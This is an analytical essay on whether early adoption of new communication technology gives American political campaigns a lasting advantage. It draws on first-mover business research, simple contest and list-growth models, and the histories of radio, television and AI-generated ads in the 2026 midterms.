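# Does early adoption of new communication technology give political campaigns a lasting advantage?

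## What would count as a lasting advantage

American political campaigns began using radio in the 1920s and television in the 1950s. Direct mail, meaning letters that ask chosen households for money or votes, became a large business in the 1970s. In the 2000s, campaigns learned to raise money online and to use large databases to decide whom to contact. Each time, people in politics claimed that the early adopters, sometimes Republicans and sometimes Democrats, had gained an advantage the other side could not overcome.

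The claim has returned with generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request. In Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders wrote that "political first-movers" were opening a gap between the parties that "could generate a systematic advantage" if AI delivered even part of its promised benefits to campaigns. They correctly expected Republicans to be the main users. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Democrats then won 258 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority either party has won in a general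 election in three decades, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* (2026).

The result is weak evidence for or against a lasting advantage, for reasons that apply equally to the older technologies.

### The claim in three links

"Early adopters gain a lasting advantage" packs three claims together, and each needs its own evidence:

1. One side uses the technology at scale before the other does.
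2. The earlier use produces a gain.
3. The gain survives the other side's adoption of the same technology.

The *first mover* is the campaign or party that uses a new technology at scale before its main rival does. A candidate who posts one experimental video is not a first mover. The *adoption lead* is the time between the first mover's use at scale and the rival's. An *edge* is a measurable gain over the rival, in votes, money raised or cost, that results from the adoption lead. A party that runs nine ads of a new kind for every one its rival runs has an adoption lead, but it has an edge only if those ads win more votes, raise more money or cost less than what the rival is doing.

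A *lasting advantage* is one that remains after the rival has used the same technology for two full election cycles, or four years. The same test applies to every technology and to both parties.

The two-cycle cut-off is partly a convention. After one cycle, a gap could simply reflect the rival's inexperience. Four years also always include one presidential election and one midterm, which differ considerably in who votes and how much money is involved. But an edge that fades after six years passes the test, while one that lasts three years fails even if it decided who became president. Failing the test therefore means only that the rival caught up, not that moving first was pointless.

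If Democrats start using AI-generated ads at scale in the cycle that has just begun, which ends in November 2028, they will have used them for two full cycles by November 2030. No election held so far can settle whether a Republican edge in AI ads lasts, because Democrats have not yet used them at scale for long enough.

### How American elections run

Democrats and Republicans win nearly every seat in American national politics, so a first mover's rival is usually obvious. Voters choose a president every four years. Every two years they choose all 435 members of the House and about a third of the Senate, the two chambers of Congress. Senators serve six years. A midterm is an election halfway through a president's term. A cycle is the two-year period ending with a national election in November of an even-numbered year.

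Candidates build organisations for a single race and usually let most of the staff go afterwards, so an advantage held only by one candidate's organisation will probably disappear when it closes. But each party also has a national committee and a separate campaign committee for each chamber of Congress, and these raise money, hold lists of supporters and pay staff from one cycle to the next.

Money comes from rich donors, outside groups and small donors, who give a campaign $200 or less in a cycle. The law caps what one person may give a candidate directly. Small donors are far below the cap, so a campaign can ask them again, which is why both parties work so hard to find them.

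The president's party also tends to lose House seats at midterms, whatever communication tools campaigns use. It lost seats in eighteen of the twenty midterms from 1946 to 2022, all except 1998 and 2002, according to Brookings' *Losses by the President's Party in Midterm Elections, 1862–2022* (2024). The average change over the twenty was a loss of about 26 seats. KPBS, the public broadcaster in San Diego, noted before the 2022 midterm that the opposing party gains 28 House seats on average at a president's first midterm, and more when the president's approval rating is poor.

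By November 22, 2026, Democrats had made a large gain of 44 seats under a Republican president. The president's party lost more seats than that in six of the twenty earlier midterms, and campaigns did not use AI-generated ads in any of those six.

### One invented race

Suppose 200,000 people vote in a House district, and in the last election each party won 100,000 votes. This year Hall is running against Reyes, and three things move votes.

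The first is the national mood. Hall belongs to the president's party, the president is unpopular, and 6,000 people who would have voted for Hall vote for Reyes. Hall has more money, though, and the additional conventional advertising wins over 2,000 Reyes voters. Hall is also the first in the district to use a new tool, which wins over another 1,000. Hall ends with 97,000 votes to Reyes's 103,000 and loses by 6,000. The tool cut the losing margin by 2,000, since each voter who switches takes one vote from Reyes and gives one to Hall, but commentators write that it flopped.

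The table shows how many voters move to Hall when the race is run again with small changes. A negative figure means that voters move away from Hall.

| | National mood | Extra money | New tool | Hall's votes | Result | Likely verdict on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad year, useful tool | −6,000 | +2,000 | +1,000 | 97,000 | Loses by 6,000 | It failed |
| Good year, useful tool | +6,000 | +2,000 | +1,000 | 109,000 | Wins by 18,000 | It won the race |
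| Good year, harmful tool | +6,000 | +2,000 | −1,000 | 107,000 | Wins by 14,000 | It won the race |

The tool is identical in the top two rows, but the verdicts on it are opposite. In the bottom row it drives voters away and still gets the credit. Someone who sees only the result of the first race knows that the three effects add up to −3,000, but many combinations do that. For example, a mood effect of −2,000, a money effect of +1,000 and a tool effect of −2,000 fit the result as well as the true numbers do.

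The same race shows what a lasting advantage would look like. Say Hall's side starts using the tool at the beginning of 2029, two years before Reyes's side. By November 2034, Reyes's side has used it for two full cycles. If the tool now moves 1,000 voters for each side, the effects cancel and Hall's advantage has ended. If it moves 1,500 for Hall and 1,000 for Reyes, perhaps because the extra two years produced better lists of supporters, Hall has a lasting advantage of 500 voters. But the national mood can move 6,000 voters, so nobody could detect that advantage just by looking at who won.

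### Why the results cannot settle it

Real races have many causes. Gallup, the polling organisation, cites 1958, when President Eisenhower's party did badly although 57% of Americans approved of his performance. A recession was just ending, and Republicans who had won House seats in 1956 with Eisenhower at the head of the ticket now had to run without him. Any new campaign technique that Republicans tried that year would have looked like a failure. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that social, economic, cultural and personal factors affect how people vote more than AI-generated content does. That seems right, but AI could still give a campaign a small edge, which would be worth having in a close race.

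Early adopters are also often the campaigns that would have done better anyway, because a campaign with money to spare can afford to experiment. Comparing them with late adopters therefore attributes the effect of their money to the tool. In 2026, use of AI-generated ads split by party, so comparing races where candidates used them with races where they didn't comes close to comparing Republicans with Democrats, in a year when voters turned against Republicans.

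Waiting for more elections doesn't help much. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, asked how long it would take to tell a skilled election forecaster from someone flipping a coin. A forecaster who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than the coin flipper. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections.

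Their subject is forecasting, but the same arithmetic applies to technology. If first movers had a 55% chance of winning presidential races that would otherwise be even, it would take about 270 elections, by the usual approximation, to be 95% sure that they would win more than half. The United States has held only 60 presidential elections, even though this test requires fewer than the forecasting one because it compares first movers with a fixed rate of one half instead of a coin-flipper who may get lucky.

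Could the hundreds of House races in a single year make up for this? Mostly not, because they move together. Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in a success rate measured over *N* contests in each of *T* elections:

Variance = σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

Here σ² is the variance of a single contest and ρ is the correlation between contests in the same year. Adding contests shrinks only the first term. For 435 House races in one election, with a modest correlation of 0.1, the variance is about 0.102σ², roughly what ten unrelated races would give. A million races with the same correlation would give about the same variance. A researcher can avoid this problem by comparing races within the same year, where the national mood is the same for everyone, but then has to explain why some campaigns adopted the tool and others didn't.

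Single campaigns are even weaker evidence. Spencer Pratt, a reality-television personality, used a lot of AI-generated advertising in his 2026 run for mayor of Los Angeles and lost. Washington Monthly (2026) acknowledged that one mayoral campaign "is not enough of a data set" for sweeping conclusions, and turned to polling on how many Americans worry about AI. That was sensible, although the worries people report to pollsters may not change how they vote.

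People may also credit a technology for a win without doubting it after a loss. In *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) recall that the journalist David Talbot and others saw social media as the strategy that won Barack Obama the presidency in 2008. Two years later Obama's party lost 64 House seats, the worst midterm loss in the Brookings table since 1938, but few people concluded that social media had stopped working.

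Relational organizing, in which supporters persuade their own friends to vote, is the campaign technique most closely associated with Obama's 2008 run. Schneier and Sanders note that people touted it as the linchpin of Democratic campaigns in both 2020 and 2024. Democrats won the presidency in 2020 but lost it in 2024. The technique is credible because non-partisan and right-leaning groups have both studied it and found that it raises turnout, a finding that does not depend on who won.

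The technology that losing campaigns use gets less attention. A commenter on the blog Schneier on Security recalled that Steve Endacott, a British businessman, stood for Parliament in Brighton through an AI persona called "AI Steve" and received 179 votes. More would probably have been written about the persona if he had won.

Coverage of the 2026 elections followed the same pattern. In September, the American public radio network NPR published Brumfiel (2026), *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, which reported that it was unclear whether such ads would turn out voters. After the vote, NPR published Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. That may well be true, but a seat count could not establish it. Republican strategists instead suggested that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads.

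The defeat also did not end expectations of a future advantage. According to the summary of Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), the data AI companies gathered in this cycle will help target future ads at very specific audiences. That could happen, but a losing early adopter can predict a future advantage after every election, which is a good reason to set the date of the test in advance.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

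| Kind of evidence | What it can contribute |
|---|---|
| Theory | Reasons to expect a lead to persist or vanish, and the conditions for each |
| Campaign histories | Who moved first, when the rival followed, and what people believed at the time |
| Natural experiments (accidents of history or geography, such as where a signal could be received, in place of random assignment) | The effect of a medium's arrival on votes, apart from who chose to use it |
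| Financial records | The size of a money gap and how many years it lasted |
| Staff records | Where the skilled people worked, and whether they or their methods reached the rival |
| Controlled experiments | How many votes a tool moves, with other causes held equal |
| Surveys | Who reports using a tool, for what, and how voters feel about it |
| Advertising counts | How much each side used a tool in public, and when |

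The last row is the easiest to read too much into. As of September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 political ads that campaigns or their allies made or enhanced with AI, most of them pro-Republican. That count and the $80 million are both minimums, since researchers can only count the ads they recognise as using AI. The figures are good evidence of an adoption lead, but they don't measure whether the ads won or lost votes.

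## Theories of why an early lead persists or disappears

In the 1970s, the standard business advice was to be a first mover, the first firm to sell a new kind of product. A pioneer could supposedly win customers early and keep them while latecomers struggled to catch up, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. People who think a party can secure a new medium by adopting it first are making much the same argument. Business researchers have criticized the first-mover argument for nearly forty years.

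### Why early firms keep or lose a lead

*First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by the business professors Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, describes three things that can keep an early firm ahead. The firm learns by doing, so its costs fall sooner than its rivals', and it may win patents. It can take scarce assets, such as good locations, before its rivals do. And its customers may find it hard to switch to a latecomer, if only because they would have to learn a new product. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which arise when a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

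They also gave reasons why a lead might disappear. Followers can use knowledge that the pioneer paid for, and they can wait until it is clear what the technology is good for and what customers want. A newer technology may give them a way into the market, and a firm that has done well with the old technology is often slow to leave it.

Copying an innovation can be cheap and quick. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites work by Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of the pioneer's costs and had duplicated 60% of them within four years, the length of the two-cycle test. Agarwal and Gort studied 46 major product innovations and found that the average time before a competitor entered fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

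Some early leads last. Money market funds are easy to imitate, yet the first fund of a given kind held an average of 29.2% of its market, compared with 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third. Boulding and Christen found that pioneers made higher profits than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. A campaign advantage that lasted 12 years would easily pass the two-cycle test.

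But researchers often found lasting leads because of how they looked for them. Golder and Tellis searched old books and periodicals for the firms that really came first in 36 product categories. Of these, 47% had failed, and the median pioneer had led its market for only five years. Vanderwerf and Mahon then took 90 tests from 22 studies and checked which research choices went with finding an advantage. Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, give the striking result. Suppose a study measured market share, chose industries that might favour pioneers, ignored differences in firms' abilities and left out firms that had died. The chance that it would find pioneers doing better was 99%. If it did none of these things, the chance was 8%. (Leaving out dead firms made no significant difference by itself, which surprised Lieberman and Montgomery.)

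Commentators on campaigns make similar choices when they judge a tool by who won and forget the losers who used it. Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", as he told UCLA Anderson Review, but that going first is better in some circumstances.

Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in *The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage* (2005) that whether a pioneer's lead lasts depends on how fast the technology and the market change. Lieberman and Montgomery's 2012 chapter explains that, in this framework, a lead is most likely to last where the technology changes slowly. This applies in slow markets, as with Scotch tape, and also in fast-growing ones, as with sewing machines, if the pioneer can sell and produce enough to keep up with the growth. Where the technology changes fast and the market slowly, as with digital cameras, a pioneer is unlikely to gain even a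 short-term advantage. Where both change fast, as with personal computers, a pioneer can expect little more than a quick profit.

Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez (2013), in *Entry Timing Strategies*, explain that rapid change can leave early entrants stuck with an older technology while latecomers build on the newer one. Europe's pioneering 2G mobile operators, for example, lost their advantages in market share and profit when 3G arrived. By the same reasoning, a party that learned to write good fundraising letters in 1975 had time to benefit from the skill, because letters worked much the same way in 1985. Learning to get usable video out of 2024's AI models may be worth little to a party by 2028.

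### Copyable tools, accumulated assets and control of a channel

Firms compete for the same customers, but most people who give money to one party would never give to the other. A Republican group that signs up a million conservative donors has not taken them from Democrats, who can still recruit a million of their own. So being first to secure scarce assets, such as donors, matters less between parties than between firms. It matters more in a primary, where candidates of one party compete for the same donors and staff.

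Switching costs and network effects mostly protect an early lead from competitors within the same party. If a fundraising website stores donors' card details and most of a party's candidates already use it, a competing website in that party will struggle to displace it, but the other party can still build its own.

Of an early adopter's advantages, learning carries over best, but it also spreads to rivals. Lieberman and Montgomery list people changing jobs among the ways a pioneer's knowledge reaches rivals, and most campaigns let their staff go after election day. Partisan staff rarely move to the other party, which slows the spread, but a rival can study advertisements and fundraising emails without hiring anyone.

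A more useful question is therefore what a rival would need to catch up. A *copyable tool* is a technology that the rival can buy or imitate without having started early. An *accumulated asset*, such as a donor list or years of voter data, builds up with use. *Control of a channel* is the power to decide who may use a medium or what it carries.

| Source of the edge | Campaign example | What the rival needs | Likely result after two cycles |
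|---|---|---|---|
| Copyable tool | Software that drafts fundraising emails | Money and a few months | The edge is gone |
| Accumulated asset | A house list, meaning the names and addresses of past donors | Years of its own collecting | The edge remains but may shrink |
| Control of a channel | A station owner who refuses the other side's advertisements | The owner's consent, a new law or another channel | The edge lasts as long as the control does |

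Controlling a channel is easy to confuse with adopting it early, because the owner of a medium is often also an early user. But if both sides had started on the same day, an owner who could shut out the rival would still have an edge, so that edge does not come from moving first.

Communication technologies often combine parts that rivals can easily copy with parts that they can't. A voter file is a database of registered voters, with added information that helps a campaign choose whom to contact. A rival can buy the software that runs it, but notes from ten years of doorstep conversations are harder to obtain. Rivals can also copy an AI-generated ad, but records of how people responded to thousands of such ads might become an asset if they still predict anything a few years later.

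### A tool the rival can copy

Economists often describe a contest with a formula in which each side's chance of winning depends on how much it spends compared with the other. Suppose A spends X, B spends Y, and A has a tool that makes each dollar *a* times as effective. Then:

A's chance of winning = aX/(aX + Y)

If the budgets are equal and *a* is 1.2, A's chance of winning is 1.2/2.2, or 54.5%. If B gets the same tool, the 1.2 applies to both sides and cancels, so A's chance returns to 50%. B can also restore even odds without the tool by spending 20% more, since 1.2/(1.2 + 1.2) is a half. With budgets of $10 million, that is an extra $2 million, so B saves money by copying the tool if copying it costs less than that.

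The formula leaves out the cost of inventing the tool. Suppose A pays $1.5 million for it out of its $10 million. In the first race A has $8.5 million left to spend, which the tool makes worth $10.2 million against B's $10 million, so A's chance of winning is only 50.5%. Before the next race B copies the tool for 65% of what A paid, or $975,000. A then has $10 million to spend against B's $9.025 million, and its chance rises to 52.6%. By the third race both sides have the tool and neither has to pay for it, so the chances are even.

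These numbers are invented, and a tool that makes every dollar 20% more effective would be a very good one. Measuring how many votes better tools move requires controlled experiments.

### A model of better targeting

Hoferer, Böttcher and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Technologies in Political Campaigns*, model the contest in more detail, with a tool that helps campaign workers find voters to persuade. All voters are persuadable, and at any moment each supports A or B. A worker visits one voter and that voter's contacts, perhaps ten people in all, and has a small chance of converting each person who supports the other side. Without a tool, workers pick these groups at random. A tool has a precision, τ, between 0 and 1, and workers who have it visit only groups where at least that share of people support the rival. With groups of ten and a precision of 0.6, they visit a group only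 if at least six of its members support the other side.

If neither side has a tool and the workers on both sides are equally persuasive, support settles where each side loses as many voters as it gains. A's share of the persuadable voters then equals A's share of the workers, which is the contest formula with *a* equal to 1.

In an even race, random visits already find groups in which about half the people support the rival, so a tool with a precision below 0.5 adds almost nothing when groups are large. The threshold is less sharp for small groups. Above 0.5, the gains grow quickly. Hoferer and colleagues show that, for large groups, a side whose tool has precision τ can hold half the persuadable voters with 0.5/τ times its rival's budget. That is 83% of the rival's budget at a precision of 0.6 and 62.5% at 0.8.

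They then applied the model to the 2016 presidential election. They put the number of Donald Trump's campaign workers at 4% of persuadable voters and Hillary Clinton's at 7%, gave Clinton a precision of zero, and gave workers on both sides a 5% chance of converting each person they tried to persuade. They then chose Trump's precision and the number of days between visits to best fit the polls, which gave a precision of about 0.8. They concluded that an advantage in targeting alone is consistent with Trump's victory.

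The calculation was almost certain to show that Trump's targeting was effective. With 4 workers to Clinton's 7 and no targeting tool, Trump would get 36% of the persuadable voters in the model, but polls gave him about 49% of the two candidates' combined support. The number of days between visits affects how quickly opinion settles but not where, so only more precise targeting could close the gap. Anything else that helped Trump, such as news coverage or doubts about Clinton, would show up in the calculation as better targeting.

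Hoferer and colleagues say that a higher persuasion rate for Trump would reduce the targeting edge he needed. According to their equations, he would have reached the same result with no targeting edge if his workers had converted 8.4% of the people they tried to persuade, compared with 5% for Clinton's.

The polls also fit groups of ten about as well as groups of a hundred, so they are weak evidence of what the tool would have had to do. If the groups have ten people, Trump's workers need ones in which at least eight support Clinton, and about one random group in sixteen is like that. If the groups have a hundred, they need at least 82 Clinton supporters, and the chance of finding such a group would be less than one in a billion if her supporters were spread at random. Supporters are not spread at random, and when Hoferer and colleagues used county results to allow for this, their estimate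 of the precision fell to about 0.75.

Calibrating the model to 2016 shows how large a targeting edge would have been needed if the campaigns had otherwise differed only in their number of workers, but it can't show that Trump had such an edge. The model also can't show whether an edge lasts, because the rival campaign never learns. If both sides have the same tool and the same number of workers, each gets half the voters.

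### A list that keeps growing

An early lead can persist in an accumulated asset, such as a campaign's house list, because the asset's present size affects how fast it grows. Money raised from the list pays for finding more donors. Suppose campaign A has a list of 1.0 million names and campaign B, which started later but now uses the same technology, has 0.5 million. If both lists grow by 50% a cycle, A's list stays twice as long as B's, and the gap widens from 0.5 million names to about 2.5 million after four cycles.

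But each party has a limited supply of people willing to give. Suppose neither list can exceed 4 million names, and each list's growth rate is proportional to the room left. A list of L million names then grows by 0.5 × L × (1 − L/4) million in one cycle.

| Cycles | No ceiling: A and B (millions) | Ratio | Ceiling of 4 million: A and B (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 2.0 |
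| 2 | 2.25 and 1.13 | 2.0 | 1.83 and 1.01 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.06 and 2.53 | 2.0 | 2.81 and 1.85 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 25.63 and 12.81 | 2.0 | 3.86 and 3.55 | 1.1 |

With the ceiling, A's edge easily passes the two-cycle test but has mostly gone after sixteen years. The gap in names grows from 0.5 million to nearly 1 million over the first four cycles, even though the ratio of A's names to B's shrinks throughout.

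In the contest formula, the chance of winning depends on the ratio between the two sides. If the lists were each side's only source of money and every name brought in the same amount, A's chance would start at 67%. Without a ceiling, it would still be 67% after four cycles, however wide the gap became. With a ceiling, it would fall to 60% after four cycles and 52% after eight. Real campaigns also have large donors and outside groups, which would make A's edge smaller if they gave to both sides equally.

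The example depends heavily on the assumption that a longer list gains more names each cycle than a shorter one. If each side instead added half a million names every cycle, the ratio would fall to 1.2 after four cycles, even without a ceiling. Determining whether real lists behave more like the first case or the second requires the financial records of direct mail and online giving.

### When moving second is better

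Some researchers recommend waiting because pioneering is expensive. Lieberman (2010), in *First Mover Advantage*, notes that established firms are usually advised to be "fast followers", entering just as a new market begins to grow quickly. They already have the staff and sales networks to expand, and they can let others make the expensive mistakes. Start-ups have fewer resources, so pioneering may be their best chance.

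In politics, party committees resemble established firms and outsider candidates resemble start-ups. If the comparison holds, outsiders should adopt new technology first, and the parties should take it up once it has worked. But Lieberman and Montgomery stress that to follow quickly, an organization needs people who already understand the technology well enough to see what is worth copying. A party therefore cannot follow quickly on AI-generated ads if nobody in it has ever made one.

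Waiting to adopt a new tool is also riskier for campaigns than for businesses, because elections have fixed dates. A firm that enters a market a year late can still win most of it, but a Senate campaign that adopts a tool too late for the election has to wait for another race, and the winner keeps the seat for six years.

The clearest formal case for moving second in an election concerns policies. *Electoral competition with endogenous leadership* (Schmidt, Karp and Streekstra, 2025) models two candidates who each decide what policy to announce and when, without knowing exactly what the median voter wants. Voters like one candidate better for reasons unrelated to policy. If the weaker candidate announces first, the stronger one can match the policy and win for certain. By waiting, the weaker candidate can take a different position and win if voters turn out to prefer it.

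Each candidate does better by moving second, and the weaker one gains more from it. When both can choose when to move, the stronger candidate goes first and the weaker follows immediately. The weaker candidate is still less likely to win.

A candidate can see a rival's announced policy immediately, but a rival's use of targeting technology may stay hidden until after the election. Candidates in the model also announce only once, while campaigns can keep copying each other's technology for years. Even so, the result that the stronger candidate benefits from matching a rival and the weaker one from being different seems to carry over to technology.

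### Does the party out of power innovate more?

If leads from copyable tools fade, the party out of power may be more likely to gain the next one. Political scientist David Karpf proposed this theory of outparty innovation incentives in *The MoveOn Effect* (2012), a book about the progressive groups that grew up online in the 2000s. He argued that the party out of power has more reason to try new technology because its old methods have just lost, while the winners have every reason to think that theirs work. Under this theory, the lead in technology should change hands as the White House does.

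Karpf also thought that each lead would be temporary. In *Rethinking Political Innovation*, an essay looking back on the book, he describes a legislator who is used to getting 20 phone calls on every issue. A group that organises 100 calls will stand out until other groups do the same, after which 100 calls is normal and every group is working harder for the same result.

The theory is plausible, but in the contest formula an underdog gains no more from a reliable improvement than a favourite does. A tool that makes spending 10% more effective adds about 2.3 percentage points to a side's chance of winning, whether that chance starts at 40% or 60%.

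Underdogs gain more than favorites from trying a risky tool. If a tool is equally likely to double or halve a campaign's effectiveness, trying it raises the underdog's average chance of winning from 40% to 41.1% and lowers the favorite's from 60% to 58.9%. This fits with the result of Schmidt and colleagues that the weaker candidate has to be different.

But the party out of power isn't usually the underdog at a midterm, because the president's party tends to lose House seats. If willingness to gamble drives innovation, the president's party should experiment more in those years. It did in 2026, when Republicans held the presidency and ran most of the AI-generated ads. That counts against the out-of-power theory, but it is only one election, and the theory could still be right about presidential years.

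The remaining part of the argument is that winners stick with what worked out of habit, which is the inertia that Lieberman and Montgomery described in successful firms. This seems to me the strongest part of the theory, and it doesn't depend on who is likely to win next time. It is harder to apply when one party holds the White House and the other holds Congress, because both have recently won.

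A party may have a reason to innovate and still be unable to. When Karpf's book came out in 2012, Republicans had been out of the White House for more than three years, yet conservatives had repeatedly tried and failed to build equivalents of the progressive groups. *Keep Winning with WinRed*, a study of the two parties' main online fundraising platforms, attributes the platforms' different origins to the people and groups around each party and what they stood to gain. People outside the Democratic leadership created ActBlue, which grew by itself, while Republican leaders had to create and control WinRed. Such differences between the parties need not reverse when the presidency changes hands.

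A lead can also end even if the rival does nothing, because trained people are an accumulated asset that shrinks when nobody pays to train more of them. Karpf's essay describes the New Organizing Institute, which trained Democratic and progressive digital campaigners from 2005. Karpf argues that big donors lost interest after Barack Obama's re-election in 2012 because the institute no longer looked new, and in 2015 it collapsed. Journalists at the time blamed bad management, which he accepts may also be true. He says nobody has replaced the institute.

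## Campaign histories of radio, television and TikTok

How long an early lead lasts depends partly on how long the rival takes to adopt the same technology, and campaign histories are the best evidence on that. They give dates, sums of money and the reasons strategists gave at the time, but they can't show how many votes a medium changed.

The political scientist Ben Epstein, in *The Only Constant Is Change*, describes a three-phase cycle that recurs through American history. In the first phase, the technological imperative, a new technology becomes politically viable. In the second, political choice, politicians and organizations decide whether, how and when to use it. In the third, stabilization, campaigning settles into a new order. Epstein counts four orders: elite, mass, broadcast and the present one, information. He finds that campaigns adopt new media more consistently than social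 movements or interest groups, and argues that social movements innovate early but that this rarely matters.

The cycle suggests that one party's lead over the other should be short. A medium becomes viable for both parties at the same time, when enough voters own the equipment. One side can then gain a long lead only if the other keeps choosing not to use it.

### Radio, 1924 to 1936

Americans owned 2 million radio sets in 1924 and 33 million in 1936, according to Culbert's *On the Right Wavelength*. The Republicans moved first on radio. In the 1924 presidential race, their national committee spent $120,000 on it and the Democratic committee spent $40,000, according to Chester's *Radio, Television and American Politics* (1969). The Republicans also opened their own station in New York and broadcast morning, noon and night for the last two weeks of the campaign. President Calvin Coolidge,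 who knew he was no orator but had a good radio voice, beat the Democrat John Davis by 15.7 million votes to 8.4 million.

Some of this exposure had nothing to do with starting early. Coolidge was already giving about one broadcast a month as president before the Republican convention, and conservative businessmen owned most of the stations, which is closer to control of a channel than to early adoption. The Progressive candidate, Robert La Follette, accused broadcasters of shutting him out, although in at least one case he had failed to book time far enough ahead. Chester counts such complaints among the reasons Congress later wrote an equal-time rule, which requires a station that gives or sells time to one candidate to offer the same to the others.

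The Democrats caught up in the next presidential election. The table compares radio use with results. The hours for 1928 and 1932 include only network time.

| Election | Republicans | Democrats | Bought more | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | $120,000 | $40,000 | Republicans | Republicans |
| 1928 | $435,000; 42.5 hours | $650,000; 52.5 hours | Democrats | Republicans |
| 1932 | About $500,000; 73 hours | About $500,000; 51.5 hours | Republicans, in hours | Democrats |
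| 1936 | 97.5 hours | 70 hours | Republicans | Democrats |

The 1932 sums are rough and come from *Radio Bears Brunt of Political Campaigns* (1936), in the trade magazine Broadcasting, which predicted that each party would spend more than $1 million in 1936. Chester reports that the Democrats spent less than the Republicans in 1932, and cites one estimate of $5 million for the two parties together.

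By the two-cycle test, the Democrats had used radio at scale for long enough by November 1930, so 1932 is the first presidential race in which a lasting Republican advantage could appear. The Republicans bought about 40% more network time that year. But the Democrats were short of money in the Depression, and by 1936 they still had not paid all their radio bills from 1932. Both parties knew how to use radio by 1932, but the Republicans could afford more airtime. They would probably have had that advantage in money even if both parties had started using radio at the same time.

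In each presidential election from 1928 to 1936, the party that bought more radio time lost. Chester concludes that the quality of radio speeches matters more than the quantity, but three elections can't establish that, especially when one took place in the depths of the Depression. A party may also buy more time, or take more risks, because it expects to lose. In 1936 the Republicans had a dull speaker in Alf Landon and a popular opponent in Franklin Roosevelt, and they ran what Chester considers one of their most inventive radio campaigns. In one program, a live Republican senator "debated" recordings of Roosevelt's old promises. Of the 66 stations due to carry it, 21 cut it off and only 23 clearly stayed with it.

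### Roosevelt's advantage

People who think radio gave one side a lasting advantage usually have Roosevelt in mind. A writer in *The Truth About The Radio* (1937) claimed that radio had "conclusively defeated" the press on election day in 1936, when Roosevelt won a landslide even though most big-city newspapers opposed him.

Roosevelt was exceptionally good on radio, but he was not an early adopter. Coolidge had used it for years, and Herbert Hoover spoke on the air 95 times as president, only nine fewer than Roosevelt in his first term. Many of Hoover's broadcasts were greetings to groups such as the YMCA, while Roosevelt explained government policy in plain language, most famously in 28 "fireside chats" over twelve years. He had practiced as governor of New York, where he used radio to reach upstate voters who got their news from Republican papers.

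Roosevelt also had the advantages of office. In his first ten months as president, he, his wife and his cabinet spoke on the radio a combined 144 times. Any president could have done the same, regardless of which party had bought airtime first.

It is hard to say how much radio helped Roosevelt. Chester reports that pollsters found his listeners were mostly people who already favored him. In 1936, 14% of Roosevelt's voters and 14% of Landon's told interviewers that campaign speeches had decided their vote, which would be odd if Roosevelt's speeches were much better. Harry Truman won in 1948 without Roosevelt's gift for radio and with even less newspaper support than Roosevelt had in 1936. Thomas Dewey did no better against Truman than he had against Roosevelt in 1944. This doesn't prove that radio made no difference, but it makes radio a less likely explanation for the 1936 landslide. Natural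 experiments give better evidence of radio's effect.

### Television, 1948 to 1964

Television became viable for campaigns within one presidential term. In 1948 Americans owned well under a million sets. By 1952 they owned about 19 million, and television could reach 40% of households, according to *The Spot*, Diamond and Bates's (1984) history of short political commercials.

Dewey could have been the first mover in 1948, when the advertising executive Rosser Reeves suggested that he saturate the closest states with spots in the last weeks of the campaign. By Reeves's account, Dewey thought this undignified. He lost. Two years later, running for re-election as governor of New York, he spent eighteen hours on television answering voters' questions. He won by more than half a million votes, and analysts credited the broadcast with 100,000 of them, though that number can only have been a guess.

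Early in the 1952 presidential race, Adlai Stevenson's campaign used television more heavily than the Republicans did. But the Democrats spent about $1.5 million on eighteen half-hour slots for speeches and only $77,000 on airtime for spots. They chose late evenings because the time was cheap. The speeches drew an average of 3.8 million people, most of whom probably supported Stevenson already, and he often ran over time, so stations cut him off in mid-sentence. The Democrats, who had won the previous five presidential elections, four of them with Roosevelt, were treating television like radio.

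Reeves, now working for Dwight Eisenhower, saw that a spot between two popular shows would reach an audience that other advertisers had paid to assemble. Eisenhower recorded forty short answers in one day in September. Reeves's colleagues then picked tourists at Radio City Music Hall and filmed them asking the questions. Twenty-eight of the spots ran in forty states from mid-October. Production cost $60,000, but Reeves said nobody knew the total for airtime because local groups also bought slots.

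Endersby (2024) points out that an independent group, Citizens for Eisenhower, developed these first spots, not the party or the candidate. Outsiders moved first, as the comparison with start-ups would suggest.

The campaign's planners did not expect a long lead. Michael Levin, who drafted the plan with Reeves's ideas in mind, proposed spending $2 million in three weeks and listed as one benefit that the spots would come too late for the Democrats to answer effectively. Stevenson's volunteers got hold of the plan, released it and asked the federal broadcasting regulator to bar the spots, according to *Rosser Reeves And The 1952 Eisenhower TV Spot Blitz* (1975). The spots ran anyway. Stevenson complained that the Republicans were selling a candidate like soap, and he refused to appear in spots himself. He was the first and last presidential candidate to refuse, according to the Museum of the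 Moving Image's *Curator's Choice*.

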